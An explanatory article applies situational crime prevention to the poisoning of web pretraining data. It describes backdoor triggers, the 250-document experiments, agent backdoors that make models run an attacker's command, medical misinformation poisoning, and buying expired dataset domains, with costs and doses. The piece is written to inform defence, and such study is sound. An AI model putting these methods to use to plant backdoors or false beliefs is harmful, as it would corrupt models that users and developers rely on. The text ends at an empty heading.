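# Situational crime prevention and the poisoning of web-scale pretraining data

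## Training data from the open web and the idea of removing opportunities

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it gets most of its ability from training on an enormous amount of text that people wrote for other purposes. Developers collect this text, called the pretraining corpus, mostly from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to get material into a future model's corpus. Data poisoning means planting or altering training data to change how a model trained on it behaves.

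Situational crime prevention is a method from criminology for reducing a particular kind of offence by changing the setting in which it happens, rather than the offender's character. To reduce car theft from a station car park, for example, it might use better locks or an attendant at the exit. The approach suits poisoning fairly well because planted text must get onto a page, into a crawl and past a series of filters before a model is trained on it. The people in charge of each stage have more control over it than anyone has over those who want to plant the text.

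### From web page to assistant

Training data from the open web starts as published pages. These contain their owners' words and, very often, strangers' words in comments, reviews, forum posts and wiki edits.

The next step is crawling, in which a program called a crawler follows links from page to page and saves copies. Several AI companies run their own crawlers, but much training data comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes archives of crawled pages for anyone to use. Common Crawl's *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes an archive of 2.19 billion pages from 43.2 million hosts, fetched between 10 and 23 April and including 660.5 million new addresses. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, an account of a November 2025 investigation by *The Atlantic*, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta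 and Amazon among the developers that have used the archives for training. Site owners can try to keep crawlers out with rate limits or robots.txt, a small file that lists what automated visitors may copy. The archives do not include pages that are posted and removed between two crawls.

The crawler saves the raw code of each page. Extraction software then strips out the markup, menus, headers and advertising, and keeps the body as plain text.

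Developers then curate this text, filtering and deduplicating it to produce a corpus. Most commercial developers say little about how they do this. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes its whole procedure, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how many web documents remained after each step.

| Step | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
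| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

These crude rules drop pages that come from blocklisted spam and adult sites, are too short or too long, are full of symbols or internal repetition, contain stock spam phrases, or are not in English. After deduplication, the Olmo team sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics, used a small classifier to divide each topic into 20 quality bands, and drew more heavily on the better bands. In their example, they drop the bottom 40 percent of a topic and include the top 5 percent seven times.

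About one crawled document in eighty reached the final mix. A planted page probably has a much better chance if it is original and in decent English, because two thirds of the documents that passed the filtering rules were exact copies of others. If the page lands in the top band, the model may be trained on it several times.

A page's chance of being kept also depends on whose pipeline it enters. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked from Common Crawl at the Chinese company Meituan and found the customary filtering rules too strict. Those rules would have kept 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion documents, while the looser set they wrote kept 34.2 billion. They also scored each document on nine qualities, including coherence, helpfulness and educational value, and used four of the scores to cut the collection to 23.2 billion. None of the nine scores measures factual accuracy,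 and either pipeline would treat a well-written false page as a good one.

In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in the corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Three quarters of the mix came from Common Crawl and 0.04 percent from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. Pretraining and two shorter stages took about 47 days for the larger Olmo model, using as many as 1,024 processors at once. This makes a poisoned corpus hard to put right, since the model may have to be trained again from scratch, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

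Developers then train the model on a much smaller set of selected text. The Olmo team calls this stage midtraining and used 100 billion tokens for it, more than a fifth of them again from Common Crawl. After midtraining, the model can continue any piece of text but does not yet behave like an assistant. To make it behave like one, developers train it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

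This process takes time. The Olmo 3 paper is from December 2025, but the model's Common Crawl data stops at 31 December 2024. A page first published in January 2025 could not have reached the model through that data, and its author would have waited most of a year to find out.

### Backdoors, beliefs and plain damage

Poisoners can want quite different things from a model.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists specific tokens, sentences and writing styles among the text triggers researchers have tried. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a backdoored model as "otherwise behaving normally", so a tester who does not know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong. Implanting a backdoor can also take few documents. Souly and colleagues did it with 250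 in 2025.

Belief manipulation has no trigger. The attacker wants the model to favour a claim, a product or a side for every user, whenever the subject comes up. Graf and colleagues test for it with pairs of rivals such as Boeing and Airbus. They take a sentence that praises one company, swap the names, and check which version the model assigns a higher probability. Such a preference is hard to recognise as an attack because the model could have learned it from the many honest writers who prefer one aircraft maker to the other.

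The least targeted aim of poisoning is to lower a model's general quality. For *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), researchers mixed gibberish into ordinary web text and trained models of several sizes on the mixture. They then measured how badly the models predicted clean documents, using a score called perplexity. The harm depended on the model's size and on how far its training had progressed.

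These types overlap. Graf and colleagues describe a poisoner who makes a model answer certain phrases with nonsense, so that people get no useful help on a topic. This is technically a backdoor, but its purpose is damage. The purpose matters at least as much as the technique for prevention, because someone who wants to sell a product through a model will give up for different reasons than someone who wants to ruin the model.

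Nearly all the research concerns text that a poisoner adds or changes. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that there is very little research on poisoning by deletion, in which the attacker removes material from the training set.

### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can also repeat planted text that it never trained on. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, which is called retrieval. The software finds a few pages and gives the model their text along with the user's question, and the model uses both to write its reply. Somebody who gets a false page to the top of the search results can therefore change the chatbot's answer the same day, without the page having to pass through crawl archives, curation or training.

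Public reports often confuse false claims that a chatbot retrieves from the web with those it learned in training. A headline about "poisoned" training data may rest entirely on answers that a chatbot wrote with search turned on. An operator can fix a retrieval problem by dropping the page from the search results, but a claim learned in training stays in the model after the page is gone and appears in answers without a link to its source.

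An article's date sometimes shows whether a chatbot found it by search or learned it in training. If a chatbot cites an article from last week, it found the article by search, because no model has had time to train on it. Asking the same question with search switched off is a better test, though imperfect. If the chatbot still repeats the claim, it learned it in training, but perhaps from a source unrelated to the suspected campaign. An article that misleads a chatbot through search today may also enter training data through next month's crawl.

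### Clarke and the setting of a crime

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, studied young offenders who ran away from hostels and training schools. How likely a boy was to run away seemed to depend more on how the institution was managed than on his personality or background. The researchers reasoned that if opportunity mattered that much inside an institution, it might also matter for ordinary crime outside. Ronald Clarke, one of the group, built situational crime prevention on that idea.

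Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, defines the approach by three features. The measures are "directed at highly specific forms of crime". They involve managing or redesigning the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible. They also make the crime seem harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable to a wide range of offenders. His 1983 definition, reprinted in Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher*, mentions only opportunities and risks.

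"Highly specific" means something narrower than burglary in general. Clarke cites a study of burglary in a British city by Barry Poyner and Barry Webb, who found that thieves after cash and jewellery went on foot to older houses near the centre, while thieves after televisions drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere discreet to park. Poyner and Webb recommended stronger security at the point of entry for the older houses and better sightlines over roads and parking places for the suburbs. Different kinds of poisoning probably also need different measures, because a backdoor in a few hundred documents and mass-produced praise for a mattress brand have little in common except that both are meant to end up in the training data.

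Clarke looks less to the police than to the people who run schools, shops, transit systems and phone companies, whose everyday operations create openings for crime. For training data, their counterparts are site owners, the operators of crawl archives and AI developers. Clarke's most instructive case is obscene phone calls, which seem random and have a sexual motive, so few people would have expected a technical fix to help. Yet Caller-ID, which threatened callers' anonymity, appears to have reduced them substantially in New Jersey. Blocked offenders may simply move elsewhere, though Clarke reads the research as showing rather little of this.

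The word "crime" applies only loosely to much of what follows. A company that fills its own website with praise for its products usually breaks no law when a crawler copies the page, and the legal status of planting text for AI models is in many cases unsettled. Situational crime prevention can also be used against harms that are not crimes. The criminologist Rob Guerette applied it for the US Border Patrol to deaths from drowning and heatstroke among migrants crossing from Mexico.

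Two theories support situational crime prevention. One is routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979. It holds that a predatory crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. Cohen and Felson argued that residential burglary rose in the United States between 1960 and 1970 because more homes stood empty during the day and televisions had become easier to carry. The College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales, counts both locks and security guards as guardians.

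In a poisoning attack, the offender might be a propagandist or a marketer, the target a page that crawlers visit and strangers can write on, and the missing guardian a moderator or a filter. The fit is imperfect because Cohen and Felson were writing about crimes of direct contact, and a poisoner has no direct contact with the model. The relevant contact is between the planted text and the crawler, months before training begins.

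The other theory is rational choice, which assumes that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward before they act. Clarke and his colleague Derek Cornish took it from economics and made it less strict. In their version, offenders make rough decisions with little time and poor information, and may want status or excitement as much as money. Poisoners have poor information because results take a long time to appear and most developers disclose little.

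### Five headings

Clarke sorted preventive measures into a list of techniques, which has grown with each revision. The current version, from Cornish and Clarke's *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (2003), has 25. The everyday examples in the table below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, and the right-hand column shows what each heading might mean for training data.

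| Heading | Everyday example | Possible training-data example |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering column locks | Exclude web domains with a record of abuse |
| Increase the risks | Better street lighting | Record the origin of each document, so that developers can trace planted text |
| Reduce the rewards | Removable car radios | Delete near copies, so that a thousand postings count as one |
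| Reduce provocations | Separate enclosures for rival football fans | Respect site owners who refuse crawling |
| Remove excuses | Roadside speed displays | State in a site's posting rules that planting text for AI models is a breach |

Some of this already happens, usually for other reasons. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which presents a mid-sized language model, reports blocking known malicious domains when processing Common Crawl. Deduplication is routine because repeated text wastes training time. It also counters the crudest form of poisoning, posting the same thing everywhere. But Li and colleagues found that the usual matching of overlapping phrases had missed clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of pages that shared one template and differed only in details such as a place name or a tax rate.

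Cornish and Clarke added provocations to their list late, after Richard Wortley, a critic from within the field, had argued that a setting can supply the motive for an offence as well as the opportunity, as when crowding and noise make people aggressive. They accepted only part of his argument, and still regard the offender who arrives ready to offend as the main problem. Provocations matter for training data because some people poison it out of anger at crawlers. The crawler that Ettinger and colleagues used to collect academic papers for Olmo 3 identified itself, obeyed robots.txt and left paywalls alone, whereas *The Atlantic* complained that Common Crawl had supplied AI companies with paywalled journalism.

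Removing excuses looks like the weakest of the five strategies here. Cornish and Clarke treat committed offenders as more or less immune to appeals to conscience. A website's posting rules might deter a hobbyist or a junior marketer, but they are unlikely to deter a state propaganda office.

In *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) apply the headings to computer crime, placing automatic software updates under effort and identity checks for money transfers under risk. They also warn that offenders can relocate an online operation with almost no effort. For example, a spammer whose server is blocklisted can change its address and carry on.

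### Crime scripts

A defender with a list of techniques still has to decide where to apply them. To decide this, criminologists write a crime script, a list of the steps an offender must complete. In 1994 Cornish borrowed the idea from cognitive science to describe the routines in crimes, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. The standard example in cognitive science is a restaurant visit. People enter, wait for a seat, read the menu, order, eat, pay and leave, and they know this sequence without thinking about it.

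The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 35* sets out Cornish's script for joyriding. The offender gets a screwdriver or duplicate key, enters a car park, loiters, passes over the cars with alarms, breaks into a suitable one, starts it, drives out, and abandons it. The script shows chances to intervene before and after the break-in, the only step most people would call the crime. Shops can restrict sales of duplicate keys, patrols can move loiterers along, an attendant can watch the exit, and a tracking device can help find the car afterwards.

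A script for poisoning would run roughly as follows. The poisoner settles on an aim and writes the text, then finds a page that will carry it. A crawler copies the page. The text comes through extraction and curation, a developer trains a model on it, the effect outlasts the later training, and at last a user asks the right question. Graf and colleagues put numbers on the middle of this sequence by multiplying three probabilities:

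P(text enters the corpus) = P(poisoner can place it on the page) × P(it comes through crawling and extraction) × P(it passes curation)

Each probability is conditional on success at the previous step. Suppose, for illustration, that they are 10, 50 and 20 percent. Their product is 1 percent, so a poisoner who wants 100 documents in the corpus must try about 10,000 pages. If site owners halve the first probability by closing some of their comment forms, the poisoner must try about 20,000. Halving either of the other probabilities has the same effect, so a defender can start with whichever is easiest to change.

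The joyrider carries out every step of his script himself and can try the next car if one is locked, whereas a poisoner has little left to do once the text is posted. Site owners decide who may post, archive operators and developers decide what the crawl and the extraction keep, and developers alone decide what survives curation. The poisoner can prepare in one way, by testing a draft on the filtering tools that some developers release to the public. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker will do this before posting.

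## The 250-document experiments

A poisoner's workload depends on how much planted text a model must be trained on before its behaviour changes. In a 2025 experiment with 72 models, 250 documents were enough to plant one simple backdoor at every model size tested. Researchers had previously expressed the amount as a percentage of the training data, which implied that an attacker would need a vast quantity of text to poison a large model.

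### Poison as a share of the data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison pretraining data and measure whether the effect lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 100 billion tokens each. The poison was a set of invented conversations between a user and an assistant, which made up 0.1 percent of those tokens, or 100 million. The researchers then used clean data to train the models as assistants.

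| Attack | Intended behaviour | Result after assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Answer with gibberish when the trigger appears | Survived, with gibberish in up to 100 percent of answers |
| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, including any private text in it, when the trigger appears | Survived, and in models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models |
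| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests when the trigger appears | Did not measurably survive |
| Belief manipulation | Favour a chosen product or a false fact, with no trigger | Survived as a consistent bias |

The false facts included the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. In the jailbreaking test, safety training overwrote the intended behaviour, but the models still often replied to the trigger with incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their briefly trained models were too weak to learn to write a coherent harmful answer. The failure may therefore not carry over to better models.

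They also tested the gibberish backdoor, the strongest of the four, with less poison, and it still worked when only 0.001 percent of the training tokens, or one million, were poisoned.

Every model trained on the same amount of text, so these runs could not show whether the percentage or the number of documents mattered. The difference is large for a real corpus, since 0.1 percent of the 5.9 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3 would be 5.9 billion tokens, two and a half times the amount from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in that model's training mix.

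### Poison as a number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues separated the two possibilities by varying the amount of clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. Most of the team worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

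The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. That came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the text this ratio called for, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and did every run three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

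The experiments tried to implant the gibberish backdoor from the 2024 study. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then a long run of random tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents learns to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to answer questions.

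To test a model, they had it continue 300 passages that it had never seen, once with the trigger added and once without. They then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N tokens)

Here p is the probability a language model gives to each token, based on the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. Perplexity is low for sensible prose and very high for random tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably degraded.

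The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Models of different sizes acquired the backdoor at about the same point in training, after a similar number of poisoned documents, and with 500 documents their learning curves overlapped almost completely. The minimum for this backdoor is presumably between 100 and 250 documents, but the team did not test the numbers in between.

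Poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled about 420,000. That was 0.00016 percent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's. The attack worked equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest.

### Why a larger corpus does not dilute the attack

If poisoning required a fixed share of the data, developers would gain some protection by collecting more text, because a poisoner would have to plant more documents as the corpus grew. If poisoning requires only a fixed number of documents, the poisoner's task stays the same as the corpus grows, while the number of places to plant text increases.

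| Size of corpus | Documents needed for a 0.1 percent share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (smallest standard run) | about 7,100 | 0.0035 percent |
| 260 billion tokens (largest run) | about 155,000 | 0.00016 percent |
| 5.9 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) | about 3.5 million | 0.000007 percent |

The last row is an extrapolation. Nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough in a corpus of trillions of tokens, and the step from 260 billion to 5.9 trillion tokens is about as large as the step from the first row to the second. The trend shows no sign of changing, but commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters.

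Clean text probably fails to dilute the backdoor because it almost never contains the trigger phrase, so the model learns nothing from it about what should follow the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

Since 100 poisoned documents failed where 250 succeeded, a filter can defeat a small campaign without catching every document. If 1,000 poisoned documents reach the filter, removing 90 percent of them leaves 100. If 10,000 reach it, the filter has to remove 99 percent to leave the same number. Measures that limit how many documents one person can plant therefore reduce the share that a filter has to remove.

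The figure of 250 covers only documents that reach the corpus. If only one in a hundred planted pages did, a poisoner would need to plant about 25,000. Anthropic also limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A model that produces gibberish on command does its users much less harm than one that leaks their files.

### Language switching and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, to test whether the pattern held for a subtler behaviour. The model still writes coherent text after the trigger, so it has to learn a specific change rather than a general collapse. Because training more large models from scratch would have been expensive, the team resumed training from a saved copy of Pythia, with poison mixed into the data. Pythia is an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and its developers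 had released copies saved throughout its training.

The experiments varied how often poisoned batches appeared and how much of each one was poison. A batch is the group of passages a model processes before each update to its parameters. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned passages the model had seen. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger mostly failed to set off the backdoor.

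In another test, the team took copies of Pythia from early, middle and late in its original training and trained each one only on poisoned batches. Four batches were enough every time, even though the late copy had been trained on four times as much clean text as the early one. Those four batches held about 4,100 passages. This is far more than 250, partly because each poisoned passage has less effect when many are packed into the same batch. The number of documents a poisoner needs can therefore stay constant as the corpus grows and still differ widely between behaviours.

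Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, gave similar results. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required. The team also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to fine-tune GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

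The exact number depended on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model's parameters. When the team cut GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80 percent rose from 20 to 90. Poisoning this stage also requires different access, because someone who can only post on the web has no direct way into a developer's private fine-tuning data, though a dishonest contractor might have one.

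### How long a backdoor lasts

A backdoor learned in pretraining matters only if it lasts until people use the model. Souly and colleagues tested this by training their German-switching models further on clean text alone, for at least 1,700 batches, or roughly 3.6 billion tokens. The backdoor weakened slowly. In one run, the success rate fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly. How fast the backdoor weakened also depended on how the poison had been mixed in, for reasons the team could not explain.

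Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with about 100,000 clean ones, Llama's backdoor almost disappeared. They also simulated safety training for the German backdoor by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. This brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in Pythia, and 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5-turbo. The test favoured the defence because the examples targeted the behaviour that the poison had taught. A developer who did not suspect a language-switching backdoor would have little reason to write them.

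Other experiments have found backdoors harder to remove. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models, but they had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning rather than through pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues did insert their gibberish backdoor during pretraining, and assistant training left it largely intact. Ordinary assistant training contains nothing that would correct a response to an unknown trigger, whereas safety training directly counters a jailbreak.

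The most worrying result so far comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested a backdoor that triggers a harmful action. The models were trained as agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer, and the backdoor made them issue an attacker's command. Poison made up 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus, and all later training was clean. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts, compared with 13.1 percent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. With the other kind of trigger, the larger model did so on only 10.5 percent of prompts. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

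This work extends the 250-document experiment but does not repeat it, since the corpus stayed the same size throughout. A single training run allows a rough comparison. For that run, Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 short documents, about 500,000 tokens in total, which is slightly more text than Souly's 250 documents contained. The agent issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts with the weaker kind of trigger and on none without it, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. An amount of text that reliably produces gibberish at the end of pretraining seems to have only a faint effect on a finished agent, although an attacker with many potential victims might accept a low rate.

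It is unclear whether larger models retain the effects of poisoning better. The agent backdoor grew stronger with model size, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted brand preference after instruction tuning. Under 15 percent of the effect remained at 1.3 billion parameters, compared with about 40 percent at 65 million. The two behaviours are very different, and neither group tested a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

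### False claims and general damage

Making a model repeat a falsehood to everyone is harder than planting a backdoor, because the corpus usually contains true statements on the same subject. In the best-known experiment on this, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ.

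The dataset was the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which together had more than 14 million mentions in the Pile. They replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant material in one of the three fields with convincing misinformation written by GPT-3.5. The resulting models gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

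The researchers then reduced the misinformation to 0.001 percent of the training data, and more than 7 percent of the model's answers still contained errors. That figure is hard to judge by itself because clean models make medical mistakes too, but NYU Langone, the medical centre where the study's senior researcher works, describes the increase in the risk of harm as significant. Instruction tuning did not fix the poisoned models, and five standard medical benchmarks failed to distinguish them from clean ones. Checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships worked better, catching 91.9 percent of the harmful content in a simulation.

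The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. At about 500 tokens each, the articles would total 20 million tokens, or 0.001 percent of the training data. The price covers only writing the text, and getting the articles into a corpus would take most of the effort. The estimate also assumes that the amount of poisoned text required grows with the corpus. Souly and colleagues found that it does not for backdoors, but they did not test beliefs. A larger corpus contains more medical writing that is accurate, so dilution may well protect a model better against false claims than against backdoors.

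Dilution clearly does help against general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* reports that the loss of quality on clean text roughly follows a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. For a fixed amount of poison, doubling the corpus halves ε and divides the damage by 2^a. If a were 1, the damage would halve, but a varies between models. A vandal who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to increase the poison in proportion to the corpus to do the same damage, while someone planting a backdoor apparently does not.

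### Poison that never shows the target

In all these attacks, the planted documents contain some version of what the attacker wants the model to learn, so a defender who knew what to look for could search for it. But in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared anywhere in the training data, so searching the data for either one would find nothing.

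The researchers had a benign purpose. A publisher might want to prove that a company had trained a model on its documents, and it would have strong evidence if the model gave the publisher's secret response to a secret prompt. To plant the secret, the researchers first worked out how training on the prompt and response would change a model's parameters. They then used an optimisation program to find different text that would change the parameters in nearly the same direction. Training a model on enough of this text makes it more likely to give the secret response, even though the text doesn't contain the secret.

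The researchers tested the method on models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with less than 0.005 percent of the tokens poisoned. They checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among the model's 20 most likely tokens. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a randomly chosen token has about a 0.04 percent chance of being in the top 20. The match in the largest model was so close that it would occur by chance less than once in 10^55 trials. The smaller models learned the secret less well.

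The method has serious weaknesses as an attack. The poisoner must know which tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) the developer uses, and must train a model in order to craft the text. The crafted text reads like word salad, and when Bouaziz and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf quality classifier on the poisoned documents, it rated all of them low quality. They did not test whether the secret would survive assistant training.

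Many developers already use classifiers of this kind, which would probably catch the gibberish documents in the 250-document experiment too. In that experiment, the poison went directly into the training data, so it never had to pass a filter. Zhang and colleagues expect belief manipulation to be harder to filter, because the poison is ordinary English prose.

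## Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

In most poisoning experiments, researchers put the planted documents straight into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could get them there. They found two vulnerabilities, both caused by the delay between checking web content and copying it. Many image datasets consisted of links to other people's websites, and anyone could buy the domains that had lapsed. Wikipedia published copies of its articles on a schedule, and anyone could edit an article shortly before it was copied. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, measured both vulnerabilities without poisoning anything.

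### Datasets made of links

Hundreds of millions of pictures are expensive to store and share, and copying them raises copyright and privacy problems. Many publishers of image datasets therefore release only a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and leave users to download the pictures themselves. One such list, LAION-5B, has five billion entries, and the pictures it links to take up several hundred terabytes.

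The list of image addresses stays the same after publication, but the pictures at those addresses can change. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the publisher and a later downloader see different content at the same address.

The simplest way to change the content is to take over the domain. Owners lease domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what appears at every address under it. Long before anyone trained a model on web data, criminals were buying the old domains of defunct banks, for example, and of code libraries that other websites still loaded. In routine activity theory, a lapsed domain in a dataset is a suitable target with no guardian, since its owner has gone and the people who download from it rarely look at what they get.

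The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then calculated how many images a buyer could control for $1,000, starting with the domains that offered the most images per dollar and excluding any that resellers already held.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 (at least) |
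|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
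| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. The paper's text gives a range of 0.02 to 0.79 percent for a "modest budget", but those figures seem to be left over from its first version, which used a budget of $10,000. Comparing the two versions suggests that ten times the money would have bought at most about twice as many images, because a buyer would start with the domains that offered the most images per dollar.

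Older datasets had more expired domains, but new ones had some too. When COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, $1,000 was already enough to buy expired domains hosting 0.1 percent of its images. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, and some of the earliest domains had expired in the meantime.

### Downloads and damage

Buying a domain after a dataset's release affects only the people who download the dataset later. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each one and logged the requests. Their servers answered each image request with an error message, so downloaders got nothing, just as they would have from an unregistered domain.

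About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. The researchers counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90 percent of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six, and those images made up at least half of its requests. By this strict rule, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The rule excluded people who downloaded only part of a dataset, which is common with the largest ones.

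They then tested what a buyer could do. The buyer controls the picture but not the caption, so the researchers picked images whose captions already contained a word such as "apple" and replaced them with one unrelated picture in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained to match pictures with captions should then learn to call the unrelated picture an apple. This worked for six out of ten targets, with 1,000 images replaced for each, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset. In a similar test, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter mistake harmless pictures for sexual content, and succeeded with nine out of ten. The domains for each test would have cost no more than $1,000 in total.

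Text corpora are less exposed to this attack because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a change of domain ownership after the crawl doesn't affect the stored copy. But some newer models are trained on pages that mix text with images, and the datasets for these often list links to the images instead of storing them. Two such datasets, MMC4 and OBELISC, were released in 2023, after Carlini and colleagues first published their warning, and neither included protection against changed images.

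Someone who wants to poison text can also buy a lapsed domain, publish whatever they like on it and wait for the next crawl. The domain may have a clean record going back years, which helps it get past a blocklist. This isn't split-view poisoning, because the developer never meant to collect an earlier version of the page.

### Looking for real attacks

After an attack of this kind, the picture at an address should have changed since the dataset's release, and the domain should have a new owner. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that showed both changes.

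The researchers had the original images for CC-3M, and found one such domain among those with more than ten images. A domain speculator had bought it and answered every image request with an advertisement. Anyone who downloaded the dataset after the sale would have got advertisements paired with the original images' captions, so the mechanism worked in practice, though apparently nobody intended to poison the dataset. For LAION-400M, the researchers compared data from November 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022, and found no sign of an attack.

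This is useful but fairly weak evidence. By August 2022, 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed at least slightly, on 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains, so an attacker's changes would have been easy to overlook. The researchers inspected a sample of a few thousand domains, did not search the other eight datasets in this way, and would have missed anyone who broke into a website without buying its domain. Their search also ended before the paper publicized how cheap the attack was.

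### Hashes

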